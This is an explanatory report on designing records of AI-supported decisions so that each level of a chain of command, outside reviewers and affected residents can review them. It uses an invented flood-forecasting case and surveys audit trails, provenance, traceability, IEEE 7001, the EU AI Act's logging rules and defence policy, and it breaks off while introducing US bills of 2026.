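# Keeping records of AI-supported decisions so that each level of a chain of command can review them

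## What a decision record is and who relies on it

An AI-supported decision is one that a person formally makes after an AI system has supplied a forecast, ranking, draft or recommendation. A doctor makes one when signing a visit summary that a language model drafted, and a flood officer makes one when deciding against an evacuation after reading a computer forecast. The decision record is everything the organisation keeps about one such decision: the data that went into the system, the system version used, the output shown on screen, what the person did next, the reasons they gave and the approvals that followed.

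People at four levels may have to rely on a decision record. The operator uses the system, and the commander approves the action. A senior authority above them answers for the organisation and may have taken no part in the decision. The outside reviewer (an investigator, an auditor or a court) examines the decision weeks or years later and may have little except the record to work from.

The word "formally" raises a difficulty, because a person can sign for a decision that the organisation's procedures had in effect already made. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a paper on hazard analysis for AI systems, gives the example of a clinician who receives warnings from an early-alert system. To draw the chain of control, the analysts had to examine whether the clinician could choose to use a warning or had to use it. A clinician who can choose is making a decision with the warning as information,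 while one who must use the warning is closer to carrying out an instruction. The signature looks the same in both cases, so a useful record has to include the rule the person was working under.

### An invented flood

The running example for these terms is an invented forecasting system that covers a district of 4,000 people. It advises evacuation when the chance of flooding reaches 40%.

| Time | Event |
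|---|---|
| The day before | An update to the forecasting model goes live |
| 23:50 | A river gauge freezes, and its reading stops changing |
| 02:10 | The system gives the district a 30% chance of flooding by 06:00 and advises no evacuation |
| 02:14 | The duty officer accepts the output |
| 02:20 | The incident commander confirms |
| 02:45 | The regional director hears that the district is at "low risk" |
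| 05:30 | The district floods |

Here, the duty officer is the operator, the incident commander is the commander, and the regional director is the senior authority. The outside reviewer is whoever investigates afterwards.

The last row doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. If the system's forecasts are well calibrated, about three in ten nights like this one end in a flood, so an officer who accepts the advice on all ten will look negligent on about three of them. The table also doesn't show that the gauge or the update did any harm. The model may have given that gauge almost no weight, and the update may have improved the forecast. Finding out requires much more detailed records than a list of seven events and their times.

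### Logs, reasons and audit trails

A log is an automatic, time-stamped list of events in a system. For the flood night it would contain a line for 02:14 with the duty officer's user name and something like "accepted". That line is decent evidence that somebody using the officer's account pressed a button at that minute, but not that the officer had looked at the gauge, knew about the update, or thought 40% a sensible threshold for a district where people were asleep. The log would contain the same line whether the officer weighed all of this and agreed with the system, or saw no alert on the screen and was already thinking about the next district.

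The missing element is the rationale, meaning the reasons a person gave for a decision, as recorded at the time. Software can't collect it by monitoring what people do. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, in which a system automatically notes events, inputs and user actions, from active record-keeping, in which a procedure makes people enter what the system cannot pick up, such as the reason behind a user's action. In the paper's survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it still kept some records by hand.

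The hand-kept records in that survey were mostly about system design and updates, personal data and organisational matters. None of the categories covered reasons for individual decisions. This is suggestive at most, because the categories come from optional free-text answers, and the respondents were workers with software experience on an online recruitment platform, most with five years or less in their roles. A fire service might well keep better records.

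An audit trail goes further than a log. It is a chronological, protected record that links technical events to the people who authorised them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for the trail to be tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect any later change. It also calls for approvals and waivers to have their own entries, with their rationale and scope. At present these tend to be recorded in informal documents and email threads.

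They argue for this with two hypothetical cases. In the hospital case, clinicians use a language model to draft visit notes, and months later the safety office notices late follow-up of abnormal test results. The reviewers need to know which version of the model was active during the affected visits, which prompt templates and settings it used, who approved expanding its use beyond a few early adopters, and how often clinicians accepted a draft with almost no edits. In many current deployments, according to Ojewale and colleagues, these details are spread over vendor documents, the configuration of the health record system, experiment trackers and email. Most of the approvals they have in mind are for releasing or changing a model, while the incident commander's confirmation at 02:20 approved one action on one night. The same record structure fits both, and the flood investigators would want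 to know who approved the update's release as well as who approved not waking the district.

An audit trail can be technically complete and still leave the reader unable to see the reasons for a decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), on AI agents in software engineering, points out that one technical report defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing", while organisations approximate it with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. Such records do not show whether the reason was good. A bare approval has the same weakness, since it only links a name to an action.

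Better protection against tampering doesn't help with this either. According to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), techniques such as blockchain-based logging prevent anyone from silently altering a record once it exists, but they mostly don't specify which events should be recorded. If a record says only "accepted", making it tamper-evident doesn't add any detail about the decision.

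### Decision provenance

The flood log starts at the forecast. If the gauge was at fault, the problem began more than two hours earlier, in equipment that may well have belonged to a different organisation. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) addresses this kind of situation. It argues that research on algorithmic accountability had concentrated too much on the insides of models and too little on the systems around them.

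Singh and colleagues started from data provenance, the practice of recording where data came from, where it went and how it was processed. Scientists use it to make results reproducible. Decision provenance applies the same methods to decisions, providing information about the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its "flow-on effects". The chain includes people's choices in designing the system as well as what happened when it ran. Singh and colleagues compare decision provenance to the way manufacturers follow parts through a supply chain.

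This is needed because when data passes from one software component or organisation to another, the senders usually lose sight of it and the recipients often don't know what happened to it before. The paper gives the example of a faulty sensor reading that sets off a cascade of disruption, which is hard to trace back to the sensor because of the gaps in time and space. This could plausibly happen with flood monitoring. The paper reproduces a list of smart-city technologies in use in Dublin as of 2016, which includes a sensor network that Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency and local authorities use to monitor river levels.

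In the invented case, decision provenance requires a record that an investigator can trace in both directions from the duty officer's screen. Backwards, it leads through the threshold and the model to the gauge readings, and also to the previous day's update. Forwards, it leads to the commander, to the words "low risk", and to anyone else who relied on the same forecast that night. The record of each step should include who supplied the data and who received it, how the system was configured and what staff did. An investigator can then narrow the search before examining the inside of any model, by checking whether a sensor sent invalid readings, a designer chose the wrong data, or somebody applied a sound model to a situation that it didn't suit. The answers may also clear people, and the paper acknowledges that operators have an interest in evidence that they did the right thing.

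The 2018 paper on decision provenance is a proposal with a research agenda and includes no trial of a working system. Software can observe data moving between components, but the paper accepts that capturing "the intentions or thoughts of employee users" needs manual effort, so decision provenance does not solve the problem of the missing rationale. The paper also notes that organisations may be harmed by the records they keep, which makes the reliability of those records a problem.

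Eight years later, practice seems not to have caught up. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, cites the idea but notes that the literature sets out what should be traceable without mapping where provenance breaks down in a large live system. Provenance can break down through ordinary copying. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one participant called the lack of traceability a significant issue at his organisation, where users copied AI-generated content into their work with no traceable provenance. This is one man's account of one workplace, but "low risk" at 02:45 is likewise an output separated from the number, threshold and model behind it.

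### Traceability

Even with perfect provenance records, an investigator could trace the data from the gauge to the 30% and then to the decision, but might still not know why the threshold was 40%.

*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term "traceability", derives a set of software requirements from them, and finds gaps between those requirements and the available tools. Kroll, a computer scientist, argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. On his account, records of the mechanism have to connect to the goals of governance, to what people understood about the mechanism, and to how they made their decisions.

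*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes at length the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which illustrates why a decision record should include purpose. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a routine crashed because a number was too large for its format. The standby and active copies ran the same computation, so both failed. The guidance software then treated bad data as a real deviation and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up, with direct losses of about $370 million. Someone following the data would arrive at the oversized number and might stop there, without learning why the routine was running. Its job was to keep the rocket balanced on the ground. It had no use after lift-off and was still running only in case of a brief launch delay. The inquiry board found that the decision to leave it running was "not analysed or fully understood"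 when the team made it, which a trace of the data flow would not have shown.

The 40% threshold is the equivalent in the flood case. In the simplest decision model, evacuating makes sense when the chance of a flood, *p*, times the loss that evacuation would prevent, *L*, exceeds the cost of evacuating, *C*. The break-even point is *p* = *C*/*L*, so a 40% threshold implies that an evacuation is 40% as bad as the harm it would prevent. That may be about right for an industrial estate at night, but it looks very high for 4,000 people in bed. Whoever chose it may have had a good reason, such as a dangerous evacuation route. For the decision to be traceable, someone must be able to find out who chose the threshold, for what kind of place, and whether it still meant the same thing after the update.

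Other writers define traceability differently. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends it to how users behave when they engage with a system, which would include the duty officer's four minutes between forecast and acceptance. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) limits it to documenting the stages of the data's life and uses "answerability" for the human chain of responsibility. Explainability is different from both because it concerns whether people can interpret a model's decisions, and a model that nobody can interpret may still have left a complete history.

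Kroll also makes clear that records alone don't create accountability, which he treats as a relationship in which one party must answer to another. To support that relationship, records must accurately reflect what happened and stay intact until the review, and the overseer and anyone who relies on the overseer's judgement must be able to tell that they do. Even such records achieve little if people ignore them or never act on them. Kroll advises deciding what to keep by starting with the oversight that is needed and working backwards to the records that would support it.

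### Why distance makes the record matter more

Working backwards means asking who will read the record. Chappidi and colleagues use a model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor owes an account to a forum, which can ask questions and respond. Most people in a chain of command are both actor and forum. For example, the incident commander is the forum for the duty officer and, twenty-five minutes later, an actor who owes an account to the regional director.

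The duty officer needed the record least that night. The officer saw the screen, heard the people in the room, and probably knew the system's usual faults, such as running low after a dry spell or relying on a gauge by the bridge that often sticks. Nobody writes such things down, because everyone present knows them. The commander got some of this in conversation. The director heard only "low risk", which was presumably shorthand for "under the threshold", but a person who hears it without the number could reasonably imagine a chance of one or two in a hundred. A director who heard "30%, and we evacuate at 40%" would at least have had something to ask about. The investigator was not in the room, so whatever the others took for granted is lost unless somebody recorded it.

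Not everyone should receive the whole record. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance data quickly becomes too complex for many of its readers, some of whom want only a list of the parties involved, while a regulator wants much more. Kroll makes a similar point about human bureaucracies, where people ask for the reasons that matter in an official's decision, at a level they can use, rather than an account of firing neurons.

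Operators need the record later, when people are deciding whom to blame. Kroll notes that people often attribute accidents in autonomous systems to "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control. If the frozen gauge never appeared on the duty officer's screen, a copy of that screen may be the officer's best defence.

### What each level would ask about that night

The duty officer would ask exactly what the screen showed at 02:10 and whether there was any sign that the gauge reading had stopped changing at 23:50. The officer would also ask whether anyone had told the night shift about the update, and whether the rules allowed an officer to recommend evacuation at 30% or required them to follow the threshold.

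The six minutes between 02:14 and 02:20 matter a lot to the incident commander. The open questions are whether the commander was confirming the forecast, the officer's reading of it, or the decision to leave people in their homes; whether the officer had doubts that never came up; and who was supposed to be watching for a change in the forecast after 02:20.

The regional director has to answer for things that were in place before the shift began. The director needs to know who authorised a new model version the day before, and based on what tests. The director also needs to know who set the threshold at 40%, whether they considered a district where people were asleep, and who decided to describe 30% as "low risk". Other districts may be relying on the same model tonight, so the director needs to find out whether they are.

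An outside reviewer would want answers to all of these questions and would have to doubt each answer. Which version of the model produced the 30%? Would the same version have produced 40% with a working gauge? Who could have known the gauge was faulty, and by what time? Did the duty officer and the commander write down their reasons before or after 05:30?

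## Setting out what each level must be able to check

Kroll advises working backwards from the oversight needed, which means choosing the software last. An organisation that chooses it first will record whatever the software detects easily. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a playbook for complying with transparency rules, criticises research on algorithmic transparency for inventing methods first and trying to understand their uses later. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) builds the safer order into an engineering process. Domain experts, who may be lawyers, managers or sociologists, list the explanations that regulations or business needs require before a data engineer designs anything.

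### From a decision to a field

Take the incident commander at 02:14, who has to decide whether to leave 4,000 people in their homes. A question matters to the commander if different answers could lead to different decisions. "Are the gauges working?" is a good candidate. Suppose that the forecasting model treats the frozen reading as genuine, that 30% is correct if the river really has stayed level, and that the model would give 60% if the river has been rising behind the stuck gauge. If the commander puts the chance of a hidden rise at *q*, the overall chance of a flood is

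0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q* = 0.3 + 0.3*q*

which reaches the 40% threshold when *q* is one third. A commander who knows that the reading hasn't moved for two hours and twenty minutes, and who can hear the rain, might easily put *q* that high. So the record needs a field for the time since each gauge reading last changed, and that field has to be on the screen at 02:10. An ordinary log of gauge values contains the same information, but only for somebody with the time to notice a long run of identical numbers.

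The same test also determines what to leave off the commander's screen. A model version number is very unlikely to change the commander's mind at 02:14, but learning that the model went live yesterday might, because it's a reason to trust a borderline forecast less. An investigator needs the version number to find the right copy of the model. The record of the update therefore needs one field for the go-live date and another for the version number.

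Other answers, such as the reasons for the 40% threshold, stay the same from night to night, so each night's record only has to link to the document that gives them. If that document doesn't exist, whoever works through the questions will find that out before there is a flood.

### Six readers of the same night

The flood timetable doesn't include a legal adviser, so we assume that one is on call and that the commander can phone them at 02:14. Residents may also read the record, though most will want it only to find out why they weren't woken. We chose the amounts of detail in the last column by judgement rather than measurement.

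| Reader | Decision and time available | Questions | Fields that answer them | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer (operator) | Accept or challenge the advice; 4 minutes | Does the forecast rest on live data? May an officer depart from it? | Probability and threshold; time since each gauge last changed; notice of recent updates; rule on departing from the advice | One screen, warnings first |
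| Incident commander | Evacuate or leave people at home; 6 minutes | How close is the forecast to the threshold? What does the officer doubt? When is the next check? | Probability and threshold; gauge warning; officer's recommendation and doubts; time of next forecast and name of the person watching for it | A few lines, or a minute's conversation |
| Legal adviser | Advise on the commander's powers; minutes by phone | Whose decision is it? Does the threshold bind them? | Decision-maker's name and authority; procedure in force that night; facts before the commander | Exact wording of the rule, short statement of facts |
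| Regional director (senior authority) | Let the decision stand or order another look; under an hour. Keep or suspend the system; days | How sure are they, and what could be wrong? Who approved the update and the threshold? Which other districts use the model? | Probability, threshold and open doubts; test results and approval for the update; reasons for the threshold; list of districts | Half a page, with more on request |
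| Outside reviewer | Reach findings; weeks or months | What did each person know, and when? Would a working gauge have changed the advice? | All of the above, with the time of each entry and any later edits; raw gauge readings; model version and settings; copy of each screen and message | The full record, with an index |
| Resident (affected person) | Accept the explanation, complain or claim; weeks or months | Why did no warning come? Did anyone consider this street? Who must answer? | Plain account of the forecast, decision and reasons; responsible body; how to challenge the decision | One page without technical terms, more on request |

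It is hard to record whether an operator noticed a warning. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a sensor manufacturer and a research institute, proposes a method using a fictional submarine patrol. When the software can't tell whether a vessel is civilian or military, it displays a warning that the officer must click to confirm having seen. The system logs the click for later review. Like "accepted" in the flood log, the click alone doesn't show that the officer thought about the warning. The officer then zooms in and recognises the suspicious object on the bow as a whaling harpoon. A log of that zoom is much better evidence of attention. The flood equivalent would be an entry showing that the duty officer opened the gauge readings before accepting.

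Only the adviser needs exact wording rather than a paraphrase, because the answer may depend on whether a procedure contains "must" or "should". *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) summarises a principle of English administrative law that a nominated decision-maker may take advice but can't hand the decision over entirely. Under that principle, an adviser would want to know whether the commander weighed the forecast or merely passed it on.

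The flood in the table comes at 05:30. If evacuating the district takes two hours, it must begin by 03:30, so a director who hears the news at 02:45 has forty-five minutes to reverse the decision. The questions about approvals and testing can wait until morning, so they shouldn't take space from the probability and the doubts.

Residents need to know what the process is for and what it does to them, rather than a simplified account of the model. Cobbe and colleagues expect most people to care about these things. They object to proposals to train the public to understand the models used on them, partly because people often have no choice about being subject to those models. Huynh and colleagues define an explanation partly by whether it lets the recipient act, for instance by contesting a decision, so the resident's row includes a route for challenging the outcome.

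### Tomsett's six roles

Other people have drawn up lists of readers. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that whether a machine learning system is interpretable depends on who is trying to interpret it, and they distinguish six roles:

- Creators own or build the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions using information from the operators.
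- Decision-subjects live with the effects of those decisions.
- Data-subjects are people whose personal data helped to train the system.
- Examiners audit or investigate it.

One person can hold several roles at once. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the work. In one of its scenarios, an order to kill or capture a target, military analysts are the operators, the mission commander is the executor, and the jurors of a later tribunal are the examiners. The roles fit the flood case about as well, with the duty officer as operator, the incident commander as executor and the residents as decision-subjects. There may be no data-subjects, since river gauges don't measure people.

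The executor role fits even less well. In the paper's loan scenario, a customer-facing employee reads the system's output and tells the applicant the result, but senior staff have already fixed the rule that turns the output into a decision. Tomsett and colleagues count the senior staff as the executors. They also report debating among themselves whether the executor in a medical case is the doctor or the patient. By the loan reasoning, if the flood staff could depart from the 40% threshold, the incident commander was the executor, but if they had to follow it, the executor was whoever set it, perhaps months earlier, and the commander was closer to a messenger. An organisation chart doesn't show which of them was the executor, which is another reason to keep the rule in the record.

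Rank is also a poor guide to how much a person knows about events. The technician who knows that the bridge gauge sticks may be outside the chain of command. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for depicting roles as fairly static and for confusing expertise with need. An auditor who knows little about machine learning might still want to examine individual cases in as much detail as a model's creator would. Roles can also change within an hour. A director who drives to the control room at 03:00 and starts giving orders is doing the commander's job and needs the commander's view, so the record should note what each person was doing at the time as well as their job title.

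Two of the flood readers don't fit properly into the six roles. One is the senior authority who must answer for the decision but took no part in it, and so isn't an executor in any ordinary sense. The other is the on-call legal adviser, who works before the decision, while the lawyers in the bail scenario are examiners after an appeal. The paper also suggests that executors who aren't operators have little use for transparency, meaning information about a system's workings and training data. That seems right for a commander with six minutes to decide, but not for a director deciding whether to keep the system in service.

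The paper sets a higher standard for review by examiners. It argues that a system should store its explanations along with its outputs, or be able to regenerate the same explanations later. Examiners may also want to change an input and see what happens, which works only if the system still responds as it did at the time of the decision. The paper acknowledges that this could be very costly for models that update continuously.

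Tomsett and colleagues call the model a first draft. They developed it by discussing scenarios, not by observing organisations. It covers the explanations that systems give, so it leaves out the officer's own reasons.

### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

A list of roles doesn't specify how much each reader should get. IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, tries to do that with a scale from 0 to 5 for each audience. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which covers users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The definition of "autonomous system" is broad enough to include medical diagnosis software that advises a person. Their abbreviated definitions for robots show how the scale works:

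| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing behaviour in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
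| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The log also contains the robot's reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels are cumulative for investigators but not for users. Scores for different audiences are independent, so a system with an excellent manual may be useless to an investigator. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, and Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. A buyer should therefore specify a level for each audience. Winfield and colleagues' invented specification for a hospital cleaning robot also gives reasons for leaving out the higher levels. For example, it sets level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

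For the flood system, even level 2 would be valuable to investigators, because a log of sensor inputs would show that the gauge froze at 23:50. But level 4 covers only the machine's reasons, so a system could score 5 for investigators without anyone recording why the commander confirmed.

The standard also has no category for commanders or senior authorities. The incident commander could count as a user, but a manual and a "why" button are of little help to someone who hears the forecast from the duty officer. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published version as including expert advisers in administrative actions or litigation. That would cover the lawyers at the inquiry but probably not the lawyer on the phone at 02:14.

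The drafting group had trouble deciding whether readers needed an explanation as well as a plain log. An explanation is the system's own interpretation and could introduce errors. For the flood case, it is sensible to keep both so that a reviewer can check the explanation against the log. The group also found it hard to set requirements for an audience without knowing why that audience wanted transparency, which is a good reason to start from decisions.

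### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues use "reviewability" to mean keeping technical and organisational records across a whole decision process so that others can assess it. They took the approach from English administrative law, where courts generally examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. A flood inquiry that took this approach would examine whether the people deciding at 02:20 considered the relevant information and whether that information was accurate.

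The framework has four stages, and the flood case has something in each:

- **Commissioning** covers procurement, defining the problem and assessing impacts. The choice of the 40% threshold belongs here.
- **Model building** runs from data collection to testing, so it includes the tests on the new version.
- **Decision-making** covers deployment, use and consequences. Putting the update into service is deployment, the ten minutes from 02:10 are use, and the "low risk" message is a consequence.
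- **Investigation** covers audits and the disclosure of records.

At each step, the organisation works out who might have to account to whom, then chooses records that are relevant to that relationship, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the recipient. A file of raw gauge readings can meet all four criteria for an investigator but be incomprehensible to the director. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of use show what actually happened, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure. They also warn that an incomplete record can direct suspicion to the wrong place. If the flood record had perfect gauge data but nothing about the threshold, reviewers would suspect the gauge even if the threshold was at fault.

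This scheme suits senior authorities and outside reviewers better than either of the others, because it starts with the decision to have a system at all. It is weaker on what happens inside a control room. Its main actors are managers, developers and users, so the duty officer and the incident commander are probably both "users", and everything that passed between them falls within a single step. It covers decisions about people's or organisations' rights, interests or entitlements, such as credit and benefits, which don't usually have to be made in six minutes. It has also not been trialled, and it leaves each organisation to choose which records to keep.

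### What decision-makers have asked for

Experts devised all three schemes by thinking about what people need. The closest thing to a test with senior officials is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), which the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with people from government assessment bodies and the intelligence community, and ran a tabletop exercise in which senior government officials responded to AI-enriched intelligence in a simulated scenario.

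The decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly, and they wanted a high level of assurance about a system's performance and security. They had more confidence in AI for identifying events than for determining causes, and they trusted AI-derived findings more when interpretable non-AI sources supported them. For the regional director, this suggests adding a field to record whether anything besides the model, such as a phone call to someone by the river, supported the finding.

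The study covered intelligence assessments, though, and it reports what officials said they wanted and how they reacted in an exercise. Officials who get corroboration may feel more confident without making better decisions.

There is less evidence about the lower levels. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied industry practitioners and identified builders, breakers and consumers of models. They found that what counted as interpretable depended on a person's role, and that people negotiated it during a project. If this also holds in emergency services, it would be better to have the duty officer and the commander settle the record's fields together than to send each a questionnaire. For operators, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) reports that it remains unclear how analysts engage with the uncertainty information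 produced by systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), or how far that information affects their trust.

None of these studies gave the same record to an operator, a commander and a senior official and compared what each could find in it. An emergency service could run a rough version of this test by hiding a gauge stuck on one reading in a made-up record, then giving each level its own view of the record and the time limit it would really have. If the commander has six minutes and misses the fault, the commander's view is missing a field or has too many.

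### One shared record or separate reports

To serve all these readers, the organisation can keep one record and generate a different view of it for each level, or it can have each level write its own report for the next.

Huynh and colleagues built the first kind for two scenarios, refused credit card applications and the allocation of school places, working with a credit rating agency and a local education authority. Their software turns an application's logs into a provenance trace, extracts the relevant facts and assembles them into sentences for a particular recipient. In the school case, the explanations could go into letters to disappointed parents and help call-centre staff answer parents' questions. Development took as little as two hours per sentence. The team avoided generative AI for the wording because it can produce untrue statements and the explanations had to meet legal obligations.

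A shared record is better for consistency than separately written reports. If the director's view takes its probability from the same field as the commander's, "30%" can't become "low risk" on the way up unless somebody adds the phrase. But an error in the shared field appears in every view. Separately written reports can contradict each other, and sometimes the contradiction is the most useful information in the file. For example, the system might show "all gauges reporting" while the officer writes "bridge gauge looks stuck". A design that generates every view from system data would lose the officer's note, so the shared record needs room for what people write themselves.

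Investigators also cannot be sure that a view generated in March matches what the director saw in January, because the layout or the data may have changed since. The organisation should therefore store a copy of each view as it was sent, with the time and the recipient.

Views also prevent much of the overload caused by giving everyone the whole record. Cobbe and colleagues note that an organisation can cause this overload deliberately as well as by not thinking about the reader. Separate reports are better for secrecy, since a report written for residents contains nothing that staff must remove before release, but its readers depend on what the writer chose to include. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving roles different levels of access to explanations, which would offer similar secrecy with a shared record if the access controls work.

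Neither design ensures that anybody reads past the summary. Hughes and colleagues recommend layers, with a main product that non-technical readers can understand and further information on performance and limitations available on request. They also propose short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. But readers won't request more information if the top layer is as bland as "low risk". In the flood case, the top layer has to contain the 30%, the 40%, the frozen gauge and any doubts the officer had.

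More detail can also make a prediction seem too certain. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, describes research that found controlling the level of detail to be one of the practices that most influence how certain a representation seems. When experts showed stakeholders their technology's pictures of the future directly, the future looked so certain that laypeople stopped seeing a need for expert guidance. Experts who were selective in using the pictures preserved more of the uncertainty. A street-by-street flood map might similarly seem more certain to a director than the figure of 30% alone would. But an expert who leaves out detail also limits what the director can question, so the record should show what the expert omitted and why.

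For the flood service, a shared record with stored views and space for people's own notes seems better than separate reports. Separate reports make sense where secrecy prevents a reader from seeing any of the shared record. Each report should then identify the entries it came from, so that somebody with access can check it.

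## Finding out which records law and policy require

The law may already require some of the fields that the flood service's readers need. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules to deal with matters such as faulty products, weapons or benefit claims, rather than review within a chain of command. Some rules are very narrow, such as California's rule for police reports drafted with AI. A service could easily comply with every rule that applies to it and still be unable to answer the incident commander's questions.

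### Logging under the EU AI Act

The most detailed duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to noticing when a system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially, to monitoring by the provider (the company that supplies it) after release, and to monitoring by the deployer (the organisation that uses it) during operation.

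All three concern how the system behaves over time. Gauge readings and forecasts clearly belong in such a log. The duty officer's "accepted" at 02:14 probably does too, since a deployer can't monitor a system properly without knowing what people do with its advice. The officer's reasons would still need a separate entry.

The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must contain at least:

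- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item is there because Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An investigator would therefore have two names, which is more than most logs contain, but not those people's reasons for confirming the match.

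The third item covers only inputs that led to a match, so if the system fails to recognise somebody on the watchlist, the minimum log needn't contain that person's image. The flood forecast was a similar miss, and a log that followed the same rule would record the least on nights when the system wrongly advised doing nothing.

For other high-risk systems, the events to log depend on the system's purpose, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The international project is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems. The European one is prEN 18229-1, a draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Under Article 40, a system that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a buyer who wants particular events logged should specify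 them in the contract.

### Six months of logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Each organisation's duty covers only the logs under its control. If the forecasting system runs on the supplier's servers, the flood service may hold none of the logs, so it needs a contractual right to get a copy.

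Six months is a short time to keep logs of decisions made during a flood. If the district floods in January and an inquiry opens in September, a service that kept its logs for only the minimum period will have deleted them in July. The service could hardly argue that six months suits the system's purpose either, since one winter's logs would be gone before the next winter.

Under Article 18, the provider must keep its technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. This documentation has to identify the system's version. The September inquiry could therefore have a full description of the new version but no log showing whether that version produced the 30%.

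The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

It's also unclear whether the flood system would count as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching emergency services. A river forecast used to advise a duty officer on evacuation doesn't obviously fit either category, though it might if the service also used it to decide where to send its boats first. If the system isn't high-risk, the service could be keeping logs entirely by choice.

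### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 comes closest to what residents need. It gives a person the right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only when the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

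A resident of the flooded district might struggle to show that anyone had made a decision about them individually. Even where the right to an explanation clearly applies, Article 86 doesn't require anyone to write the explanation down when they make the decision. But an organisation that waits for a request will have to reconstruct its reasons, possibly months later and with a lawyer present. An explanation of the "main elements" would tell the person little if it omitted why the commander followed the advice, so organisations have a good practical reason to record the rationale at the time.

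The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so the Act could apply if an army lent its flood model to a civilian rescue service. For a purely military chain of command, the rules on records have to come from national law and the armed forces' own policies.

### US and UK defence policy

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including "traceable". This principle calls for staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how people develop and operate it, with methods, data sources and design documents that others can audit. This would help the regional director's equivalent find out who tested an update, but it would be much less useful for establishing what happened between 02:10 and 02:20 on a particular night.

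Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas found that the directive was still in effect and left the meaning of "appropriate" open. The directive controls how the department designs, tests and approves weapons, but it does not require a record of each decision to use one.

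A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. To answer that, they need to know what the commander had heard about the source and age of the intelligence, and about any doubts people had expressed.

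The UK Ministry of Defence published its own directive, JSP 936, in 2024. It covers the governance, development and assurance of AI throughout a system's life.

### The US bills of 2026

Several proposals before the US Congress would add a duty to keep records about individual uses of force. The most important is part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The versions for fiscal year 2027 are H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

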